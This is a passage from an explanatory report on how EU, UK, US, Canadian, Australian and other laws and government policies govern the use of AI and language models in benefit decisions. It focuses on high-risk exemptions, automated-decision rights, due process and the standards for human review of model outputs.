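Some existing products would be exempt for some uses and high-risk for others. A European version of Code for America's SNAP Policy Navigator would be exempt when it explained in general how the programme counts income. It would probably be high-risk when a caseworker asked how a pay rise affected one client's benefits, and caseworkers would type both questions into the same box. Even if a supplier's terms of service rule out a high-risk use, the European Commission will treat the system as intended for that use if the supplier's sales materials and examples promote it.

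The distinction is even finer for emergency calls. The Commission leaves transcription off the list because the software does not itself evaluate the call, even though a call-taker may use the transcript to choose the call's category.

Claimants' conversations with chatbots may also fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission gives no example of a benefits chatbot for the public, but its credit examples treat tools that help people fill in an application and tell them how their answers may affect the result as outside those rules. If the same reasoning applies to benefits, the rules would not protect a person who gives up on a claim because a chatbot wrongly told them they earn too much. That person would still have a right to know they were dealing with AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that this right has applied since 2 August 2026.

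The Act also leaves out much older software. Under its definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, an unofficial consolidated text). Software that only applies rules written by people normally falls outside that definition. The Act might therefore not apply at all to a copy of Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud.

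### A model that only summarises a file

Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is on the list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The supplier makes this judgement itself and must show that the system meets one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders, or a task that prepares for an assessment. It may improve work a person has already finished. It may also detect departures from past decisions, if it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

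The European Commission thinks a tool that summarises medical reports can qualify, because it only condenses information and the caseworker must review the relevant parts of the reports before deciding. A tool that summarises an interview can qualify if the caseworker was at the interview and can check the summary.

The SNAP household whose file contained a clinic's letter shows how much depends on that review. A caseworker who opens the medical documents will find the letter, but one who reads only the summary will miss it, and the summary will plainly have influenced the outcome. The software and its output are the same in both cases. Yet the exemption depends on the system's intended purpose, which the supplier sets out in its instructions and sales materials. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that the system is intended for caseworkers who read the documents carefully, even if the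 agency's caseworkers don't have time to do so.

The guidelines are hard to reconcile on this point. Under them, a supplier cannot escape high-risk status merely by requiring human involvement, and software that labels material as "useful" or "less useful" to the assessment does not qualify for the exemption for narrow tasks. Deciding what to leave out of a summary involves the same choice. A court might well be stricter than the Commission, which accepts that exceptions to the high-risk rules should be read narrowly.

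A summary tool loses the exemption if its summaries feed a second model that recommends a result, because the Commission assesses the two together and the combination is high-risk. It also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability. Repeating a claimant's income in a summary may not be profiling, but describing the claimant's account as unreliable probably is. An agency that uses an exempt summary tool to recommend refusals can take on the supplier's legal duties as well as its own.

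A supplier that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They did shorten the entry. The supplier must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise why the system meets it. A claimant's lawyer can therefore find out that the supplier considers a tool "preparatory" but not why, although national authorities can demand the full assessment.

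### What the Act requires of suppliers and agencies

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

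Article 26 requires the agency, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell claimants when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a benefits dispute, because an appeal can easily reach a judge after the agency has lawfully deleted the record of what the model produced.

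Article 27 also requires a public body or a private provider of public services to assess the effects of such a system on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

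None of these articles requires a person to approve each refusal. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for identifying individuals remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A benefits agency could let software refuse claims while supervisors monitored it, if this oversight suited the risks. Article 86 entitles the claimant to an explanation, but not to a new decision by a person.

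### When the EU duties start

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

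Law firms disagree about which AI systems for public authorities get a later deadline of 2 August 2030. Cooley lists it as the new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) applies it to "any type of AI system" meant for them, but does so in a note on systems already on the market. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* limits it to certain systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026.

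Kennedys is right that the August 2030 deadline applies only to existing systems, which the amended Act now defines as those on the market or in service before 2 December 2027. Article 111(2) exempts existing systems unless their design changes significantly, but requires those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 "in any case". Article 113, which sets the starting date for Annex III, makes no exception for public authorities. The regulation's preamble also describes Article 111(2) as a grace period for systems already on the market. The European Commission reads it the same way in its answers to common questions, although it misstates the date as 31 December 2030.

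| System intended for a public authority | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| First on the market or in service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already on the market or in service, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already on the market or in service, with a significant design change from 2 December 2027 | When the design changes |

The grace period covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that places one unit on the market in time can later sell identical units to other agencies. An agency that starts using such a system in November 2027 has more than two and a half years before the duties apply. During that time, the supplier may replace the underlying language model more than once. The regulation does not settle whether such a replacement is a significant design change, and suppliers have a strong incentive to argue that it is not.

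The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, Article 111(2) exempts the operators of existing systems from the whole regulation, so a claimant is unlikely to be able to use the right before December 2027.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives claimants in the EU some protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing or cutting a benefit clearly has such effects.

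The right in Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Unlike a company, a government can therefore pass a law that permits its own agencies to automate decisions. The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive information, which matters for disability benefits.

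The word "solely" could also leave a loophole, since an agency might ask someone to sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau to explain its score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it only supplied a number, while its customers made the decisions.

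The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bureau that could explain the score would say it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision could not explain the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose caseworkers almost always follow a model's recommendation to refuse a claim. The recommendation may then count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance, whereas a language model's summary contains no score and may recommend nothing. That makes it harder to show that a caseworker drew strongly on the summary. The best evidence would be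 how often caseworkers depart from the model's output, which a claimant cannot easily find out.

Britain has moved away from the EU rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Approving a decision without considering it should not meet that test, although the Act does not specify how much a reviewer must read. A minister may make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

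The larger change is that the new articles generally permit significant automated decisions, which the old article banned unless an exception applied. The organisation must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information are still mostly banned, but an agency can make them if the law authorises them and there is a substantial public interest.

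People use these rights after a decision, which is too late for an emergency caller whom a computer has wrongly placed at the back of the queue.

### Limits on full automation in Finland, Germany and France

The GDPR lets national laws authorise automated decisions, so what an agency may automate depends heavily on national law. Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to let authorities decide cases automatically, but only if nothing in the case requires individual judgement or a person has already dealt with the part that does. The software must also follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. A large language model relies on patterns learned from text instead of such rules, so a Finnish agency cannot let one decide a claim by itself. The restriction applies only when no person decides, so it doesn't cover an official who uses a model's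 summary and then signs the decision.

Germany has one rule for general administration and another for social benefits. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or margin of judgement. The rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, is looser. It allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it does not explicitly exclude discretionary decisions.

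The social benefits rule contains a safeguard that the general rule applies less directly. The authority must take account of relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and that the automated process would not pick up. For example, software that reads only the boxes on a form would miss an attached letter from a clinic, so the authority needs some way to notice the letter and send the case to an official. A language model could help with this, but somebody would still have to measure how often it misses letters.

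French law permits administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, under several conditions. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and must be able to explain, in detail and in a form the person can understand, how it applied the algorithm to them. It may not use sensitive data, such as health records, for such a decision. It also may not let an algorithm alone rule on an administrative appeal, so a human must take part in deciding appeals.

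The Constitutional Council approved these rules in June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC, but barred agencies from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. It also barred them from relying solely on an algorithm whose operating principles they cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret.

Most language models do not change while they are in use, so a fixed version may not be revising its own rules. The problem is more likely to arise if a supplier updates the model without the agency's approval. Even with a fixed version, the agency would have to explain in detail how the model treated an individual claimant, and a plausible explanation written by the model would not be enough. The French conditions therefore probably rule out a language model as the sole basis for a refusal. As in Finland, the conditions have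 far less force if an official makes the final decision with the model's help.

### Laws that let a computer decide

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make any decision that an officer could make for the Secretary of State, as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. That officer does not have to see the claim.

Parliament passed section 2 when benefit computers applied fixed rules, but its wording does not exclude a language model. The section also does not define what being responsible for a computer's operation involves. The responsible officer might test the system every week or only call the supplier when it breaks down. Section 2 does not override data protection law, so if a computer refuses a claim without meaningful human involvement, the claimant can still ask for a person to intervene.

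Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 similarly lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under their control, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. A decision is therefore not invalid merely because a machine made it, but section 6A does not make a wrong decision lawful. Deanna Amato challenged a debt raised against her under the Robodebt scheme, the government conceded the case, and in 2019 the Federal Court declared the debt invalid. Averaged income was not enough to show that she owed the money, and would not have been enough even if an official had done the averaging by hand.

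Laws of this kind also answer a question that arose in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Full Federal Court of Australia decided in 2018. Pintarich owed a large sum in tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a program that produced letters from a template, and the letter went out without the officer reading it. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000 by a certain date and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that it still wanted more interest.

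Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a decision to waive the interest, but the officer had never made one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change with technology because officials increasingly leave all or part of their decisions to machines. Kerr also thought that letting an agency disown a letter like this one would undermine fair administration.

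The majority's view protects the agency from its own software's mistakes but does not protect taxpayers. The problem could recur with generative AI if, for example, a caseworker decided to suspend a debt for three months and a model drafted a letter announcing that the agency had cancelled it. Section 6A helps the claimant if the department arranged for a program to make the decision, but it offers much less if a person decided and the program only wrote the letter, which is how most agencies describe their use of language models.

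### Due process and benefit cuts in the United States

No general federal statute in the United States gives people a right to a human decision. The main protection is the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking someone's property without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property for this purpose. New York City had been ending welfare payments after a short notice and a chance to object in writing, and offering a hearing only afterwards.

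The court required a hearing before the payments stopped. Recipients must know the reasons and be able to present their case in person and question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result. The justices assumed the decision-maker would be a person, as they had no reason to consider software that could hear a case. The Supreme Court has not since ruled on whether the decision-maker must be a person.

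*Goldberg* concerned people who were already receiving welfare. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although many lower courts have held that they do. The ruling protects people even less if they never applied because a chatbot gave them wrong advice.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court decided that the government could stop disability insurance payments without holding a full hearing first. It introduced a test with three factors, which courts still use to decide how much procedure someone is owed:

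- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Suppose the SNAP household with the clinic's letter has been receiving $769 a month. When it reapplies, a model leaves the letter out of its summary, and the agency cuts the benefit to $679. The household argues that due process required a caseworker to read the medical documents before the cut.

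The private interest is $90 a month, or about 12 percent of the household's food benefit. In *Eldridge*, the court gave less weight to disability insurance than to welfare because eligibility for disability insurance does not depend on financial need. SNAP eligibility does, which helps the household's case. But the household has lost only part of its benefit and can recover the money if it wins a hearing.

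The second factor depends on how often summaries leave out important documents. Suppose two summaries in every 100 omit a document worth $90 a month to a household, and a caseworker who read the file would notice half of those omissions. Reading 100 files would then save one household $1,080 over a year, or $10.80 per file read. If reading a file costs the agency less than that, the safeguard is worthwhile even if a dollar matters no more to the household than to the state. If it costs more, a court has to judge how much extra weight to give the loss of food money.

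The household could lose even with favourable figures, because the Supreme Court did not reduce the test to a calculation like this. Under *Eldridge*, courts consider whether a procedure works for the general run of cases, and a judge might see one error in 100 as a rare exception. The agency may also never have counted the omissions, in which case the court would be comparing a cost that the agency can document with a benefit that nobody has measured. Unless the judge holds the missing evidence against it, an agency that fails to test its software can end up better off in court than one that tests and finds errors.

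Even if the household won, the court might order a clearer notice or a quicker hearing instead of requiring a person to check every file. *Eldridge* lets a court choose among safeguards, and its test does not favor human review over a more accurate program.

### The rule that public employees decide SNAP claims

SNAP has a stricter rule than the Constitution. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, the state employees who decide that households qualify, known as certifying them, must work under a merit system, which bases hiring and promotion on ability and protects employees from political pressure. USDA regulations also bar anyone who does not work for the agency, including volunteers, from conducting eligibility interviews or certifying households. A contractor can run a call centre or collect documents, but a public employee must make the decision.

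The 2025 federal law that made states with high error rates share the cost of benefits did not repeal this requirement. Members of Congress have introduced bills to let contractors or temporary staff do more of the work when agencies are short-staffed, an idea that becomes more attractive as errors cost states more.

Congress wrote SNAP's merit-system rule with contractors in mind, but the rule is also an obstacle for a state that wants a model to deny claims by itself, because software is not a merit-system employee. SNAP's hearing rules similarly limit who can decide appeals, requiring an impartial official who was not directly involved in the decision under appeal. In unemployment insurance, the Social Security Act entitles people denied benefits to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. A state that wanted to replace its referees with a tool like Nevada's would have to persuade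 a court that the software was such a tribunal.

The SNAP staffing rule specifies who must employ the decision-maker but not what that person must read. An eligibility worker who accepts a model's recommendation after ten seconds complies with the rule as much as one who opens every document. To challenge the first worker's decision, a household would have to show that the result was wrong or the procedure unfair, and the state would first point to the worker's signature as evidence that a person had decided.

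## Government frameworks for using generative AI

A signature shows that an official approved a decision, but not that they considered it. Several governments have written policies that require more than a signature. Managers enforce these policies on civil servants, much as they enforce an expenses policy. A government can replace such a policy far more quickly than a statute, and claimants can seldom enforce it in court. The agency that buys the software usually also assesses its risk and checks whether its own staff follow the rules.

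### Britain's move from all decisions to high-risk ones

In January 2024, the UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* gave civil servants ten principles for using generative AI. The fourth called for "meaningful human control at the right stage". A trained and qualified person had to review the tool's outputs, and departments had to validate every decision those outputs had informed. Read literally, this covered decisions to grant a claim as well as to refuse one, whether the caseworker had signed a draft written by the model or only read its summary.

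Nobody can check each reply from a website chatbot before the user sees it, so the framework moved human control to other stages. Departments had to test the chatbot before launch and check it regularly while it was live. They also had to let users report bad answers for a person to review, although this works only if users can recognise a bad answer.

The framework also advised departments not to let generative AI make significant decisions alone, such as those involving someone's health or safety. They were to keep it out of "safety-of-life systems", which seem to include emergency call handling, and out of decisions where they had to be able to explain every step. The UK Government based this advice on the technology's limitations at the time, which it expected to change rapidly. The advice was therefore a judgement about the models of early 2024 rather than a view that certain decisions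 belong to people, and it loses force as models improve.

In February 2025, the UK Government (2025) withdrew its earlier framework and published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which covers generative AI and other kinds of AI. The Playbook's fourth principle requires people to validate "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI", whereas the 2024 wording covered all decisions. There is a reasonable case for the narrower duty, because checking routine awards leaves staff less time to check refusals. But each department must now determine which decisions are high-risk before staff know what to check, and an error that looks small in the department's accounts may be a large part of a household's food budget.

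The Playbook is guidance and carries no penalty of its own. Departments check their own compliance through documented review procedures and either an AI review board or a programme board. The Playbook also describes a separate duty, under which central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must publish a record of any algorithmic tool they use in making decisions. This record is more useful to outsiders than the internal checks because a claimant's adviser can use it to find out that a tool exists, which is often the hardest part of challenging it.

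A reviewer may miss errors even in a department that follows the Playbook. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, a voluntary 2025 guide from Government Communications, helps explain why. It came from the team behind Assist, a generative AI tool that communications staff use in more than 200 government organisations. In one of the toolkit's invented scenarios, a manager called Sarah uses AI to sift job applications. Her employer requires managers to check the scores but makes the training optional. Sarah changes nothing because each score comes with a short rationale that sounds plausible, and she assumes that her employer would not have supplied an unreliable tool.

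In another scenario, the head of a team cuts staff because he expects AI to save time. The remaining staff have to manage the AI systems as well as do the work that still needs a person. A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake by cutting caseworker posts to pay for a drafting tool, leaving the other caseworkers less time to check its drafts. Government Communications built these scenarios as thought experiments because there were few past failures to study. They are useful for planning, but they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

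### Canada's impact levels

Canada bases the duty of human oversight on how much harm a system could do. In 2019 the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is binding on most of those departments. The directive covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone sign the result. It does not cover provincial services, such as the child welfare agency that Moon and colleagues studied.

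Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are moderate at most and probably reversible, the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

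A department can lower a system's level by reporting that it has safeguards. Level III begins at 51 percent of the maximum score, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of the points available for safeguards has its score reduced by 15 percent. A system that scored 58 percent would then fall to level II, and the department could let it decide alone. The reduction has some logic, since carefully prepared software should need less supervision, but the questionnaire does not measure how many errors the safeguards catch.

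Benefit refusals are hard to place on this scale because the harm can be only partly reversible. A claimant who wins an appeal gets the money, but not a home lost while waiting. At every level, the department must tell people how to challenge the decision. A senior official in each department is responsible for compliance. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows.

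### Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands

Australia relies more on disclosure. Its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024 and binds federal departments and most agencies outside defence and intelligence. Each must name an accountable official and publish a statement about its use of AI, including any use that could significantly affect the public without a person reviewing the output. A second version took effect in December 2025 and is phasing in impact assessments for riskier uses, along with a named owner for each of those uses. The policy does not require a person to make any particular type of decision.

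Journalists and senators can hold a department to public statements such as the Department of Social Services' promise to check every output. That promise would be more informative if the department also disclosed how many outputs its staff corrected, because staff who never correct anything may have an excellent tool or may not be reading the outputs.

New Zealand's 2025 guidance on generative AI in the public service advises agencies to check what the tools produce and to keep people accountable for it. An older voluntary pledge, the Algorithm Charter of 2020, is more useful to someone who has been refused a benefit, because agencies that sign it promise to explain the role people play in decisions informed by algorithms and to provide a way to challenge those decisions. An agency that breaks the promise faces criticism but no set penalty.

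In January 2025, the Dutch government relaxed its policy on generative AI. In December 2023, it had in principle barred central government staff from using generative tools it had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT, mainly because of privacy and copyright concerns. The 2025 government-wide position permits generative AI on conditions, including a risk assessment before use. It also covers municipalities, which decide claims for social assistance. Its controls mostly apply before a tool goes into use, and the limits on automated refusals come from data protection law and the EU AI Act.

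### The high-impact test for US federal agencies

The main policy for US federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration policy and told agencies to adopt AI faster while controlling the uses that could do the most harm.

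M-25-21 covers AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so it applies to the Social Security Administration but generally not to the state agencies that decide SNAP claims. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS even if a federal agency ran it.

The memo's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes deciding applications for critical federal benefits, deciding whether people remain eligible, detecting benefit fraud and performing safety-critical functions of emergency services. It also includes translation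 that directly informs an agency's decision, whereas the European Commission exempts the translation of benefit applications from the EU's high-risk rules.

For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it;
- assess its likely impact, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment;
- monitor its performance and look for harmful effects;
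- train the staff who use it;
- provide human oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

None of these practices requires a person to approve each decision. Under the memo alone, an agency could let a model refuse claims by itself if the general oversight suited the risk and claimants could reach a human reviewer afterwards.

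The testing requirement suits generative AI well. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it by entering prompts and checking the outputs, or have the supplier run the agency's own test cases. For instance, the agency could have the model summarise several hundred old files that contain medical letters, then count how many letters the summaries leave out. A supplier's trade secrets do not justify skipping such a test.

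OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a benefits process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The phrase "principal basis" is the weak point, because a tool that does not make the decision directly can still have a large effect on the outcome. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, said that agencies have often ruled out high-impact status for any tool that does not make the decision directly, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

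The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, explains "principal basis" in more detail in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The document concerns job applicants and gives OPM's own view, developed in consultation with OMB. Whether AI output is a principal basis depends on what actually justified the decision. If an official examines the applicant's documents and decides from them, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without examining the documents, that output is a principal basis, even if the official procedure includes a review. OPM asks for particular care when the AI recommends rejecting someone. If the official records reasons that merely restate the AI's, without checking them against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

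### Waivers, pilots and shutdowns

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the memo's seven practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This sanction is severe, but the agency's own chief AI officer is mainly responsible for overseeing compliance. OMB can demand reports. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who is refused benefits cannot sue under it.

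The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog of claims might be tempted to use the second ground. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary when they decide that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact, so outsiders can see at least part of the reasoning.

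Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible". The exemption matters because FedScoop found that most of the AI uses agencies report are still in pilots or earlier stages. An agency needs some room to experiment, but a claimant wrongly refused during a pilot loses as much money as one refused later. Running the model on closed cases would let the agency learn without that risk.

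Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in how many uses they disclosed as high-impact. Some variation is natural, since a benefits agency affects more people's rights than a space agency does. But the inventory counts each tool as one use, whether it drafts a million refusal letters or books meeting rooms, which makes it hard to judge how much is at stake.

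### New contract terms and a new name

OMB added rules for buying large language models in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts require models to meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agency staff must have a way to report outputs that violate those standards. A caseworker could presumably report an output that cites an invented regulation, but the memo doesn't specify when caseworkers must check for one. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

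In September 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new official documents. The term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies it to existing AI, such as a model that summarises pay stubs. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that earlier documents stay as they are and that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers.

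M-25-21 therefore appears to remain in force under its old wording. OPM was still treating it as the controlling policy in late August, a month before the order. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" on 6 December. Anyone looking for an agency's policy on automated benefit decisions now has to search for both terms.

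The order could matter more later, because it also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. It currently uses the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, while M-25-21 uses one from a 2019 defence law. If Congress changed only one of them, a tool could count as SI under the new law but not as AI under M-25-21, which requires safeguards, or the reverse.

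### Oregon's review form

States have to write their own rules for the benefits they administer. Oregon's policy on responsible AI use includes a two-page document on human review, *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, 16 June 2026). Agencies must specify what a reviewer has to check, who may do the checking and who gives final approval. Review is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and accepts responsibility for any errors before releasing it.

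The detailed example is for low-risk internal work that doesn't affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. This is a sensible way to find wrong figures, but it is poor at finding omissions.

Oregon accepts that checking a sample may be enough for repetitive work, such as converting scanned pages into text. An agency can learn from a sample that the software misreads, for example, one pay stub in 200. But sampling won't protect a household whose misread pay stub wasn't checked, so the agency would also need to show claimants the income figure it recorded and let them correct it.

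For higher-risk uses, the form requires a more detailed account of the risks and "concrete mitigations and safeguards", but leaves the agency to choose them. The agency also decides whether to log reviews and whether to audit the log. In many cases, a signed document or closed ticket is enough to record that a review took place, which avoids pointless paperwork but doesn't show how careful the review was. The form sets no penalty for a careless review beyond the reviewer's personal responsibility. An agency that gives someone 80 letters a day to approve could use that responsibility to blame the reviewer for the results of its own staffing decision.

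### Oversight that begins before the purchase

Writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub in September 2025, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban proposed spreading oversight across the system's whole life, which would put fewer demands on that last reviewer.

An agency following this approach would first ask why it wants a tool that drafts refusals. If the delays come from missing documents, a tool that helps claimants send the right papers may do more good than faster refusals. If the agency still wants the drafting tool, the contract should let it suspend the tool, and someone should watch for a rise in refusals and have the authority to turn the tool off. These safeguards would add to the check by the official who signs each letter.

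M-25-21 includes many of the same safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and a plan to stop using a faulty system. But OMB starts by telling agencies to remove barriers to AI, while Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban start by wanting agencies to have a real option not to use it. They also want current benefit recipients to have a say in oversight, whereas OMB asks for public feedback "where appropriate". Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, would also require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

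Agencies face no consequence for ignoring the proposal because it has no legal force. A legislature or governor could adopt parts of it. The easiest parts to enforce would be those that leave a dated record, such as a public meeting before the purchase or a contract clause allowing suspension. It would be harder to check whether officials had seriously considered buying nothing.

### One refusal under three frameworks

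Suppose a claimant applies for a benefit that requires medical evidence. The file has 80 pages, and page 61 is a specialist's letter that supports the claim. A model reads the file and drafts a refusal, stating that the evidence does not show the claimant is unable to work. An official with many other drafts to clear checks the name, dates and regulation, finds no mistake and signs without opening page 61.

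OMB lists deciding benefit claims in a US federal agency as a presumed high-impact use of AI. By OPM's reasoning, the presumption should stand because the official's reasons merely repeat the model's, so the agency would have to follow the seven practices. Testing might have revealed beforehand that the model overlooks letters deep in long files, and the claimant should be able to get a human review. But the memo does not directly require the official to open the file.

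If the agency's written procedure requires officials to read the whole file and give their own reasons, then by the same reasoning the draft is generally no longer a principal basis for the refusal, and the agency can drop the minimum practices. It must decide this for the tool as a whole, usually before anyone knows how officials will behave under pressure. If officials later stop reading the files, the use becomes high-impact again, but the agency may no longer be doing the monitoring that would reveal this. OPM's advice on hiring partly closes this gap because it calls for sample accuracy checks even when a use is not high-impact. A benefits agency would be wise to do the same, although the advice does not apply to it.

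In a British department, the 2024 framework would have required a trained person to validate the refusal simply because generative AI had contributed to it. The Playbook requires human validation only if the department regards the refusal as high-risk, which it should if the claimant depends on the money for food or rent. The person must then validate the decision itself as well as the letter's dates and legal references, because these could all be correct even if the claimant qualifies. A central department would also have to publish a record of the tool.

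In an Oregon agency, the official's signature could serve as the record of human review. The low-risk checklist includes checking conclusions as well as names and dates. To check the conclusion about the medical evidence properly, the official would have to open the file, because the letter would be missed by scanning only the draft. Since a refusal affects someone's rights, the agency should flag the tool as higher-risk and write stricter instructions, such as requiring the official to list the medical documents they read. Oregon's form allows such instructions but does not require them.

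| | OMB, M-25-21 | UK Government, Playbook | State of Oregon, review form |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the stricter rules apply? | When the draft is a principal basis for the refusal | When the refusal is a high-risk decision | When the agency flags the tool as higher-risk |
| What must a person do? | Provide oversight that suits the risk | Validate the decision | Confirm that the letter is correct and take responsibility for it |
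| Who checks compliance? | The agency's chief AI officer, who reports to OMB | The department's own review or programme board | The agency, which may audit its review log |
| What happens on breach? | The agency must stop using the tool | No set penalty | No set penalty |

The claimant's position is similar in all three places. A breach of the framework does not cancel the refusal, so the claimant has to appeal under the law that governs the benefit. The claimant should win that appeal if someone reads the letter on page 61, but cannot tell from the refusal that nobody has read it.

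## What a reviewer must do, and why errors get past

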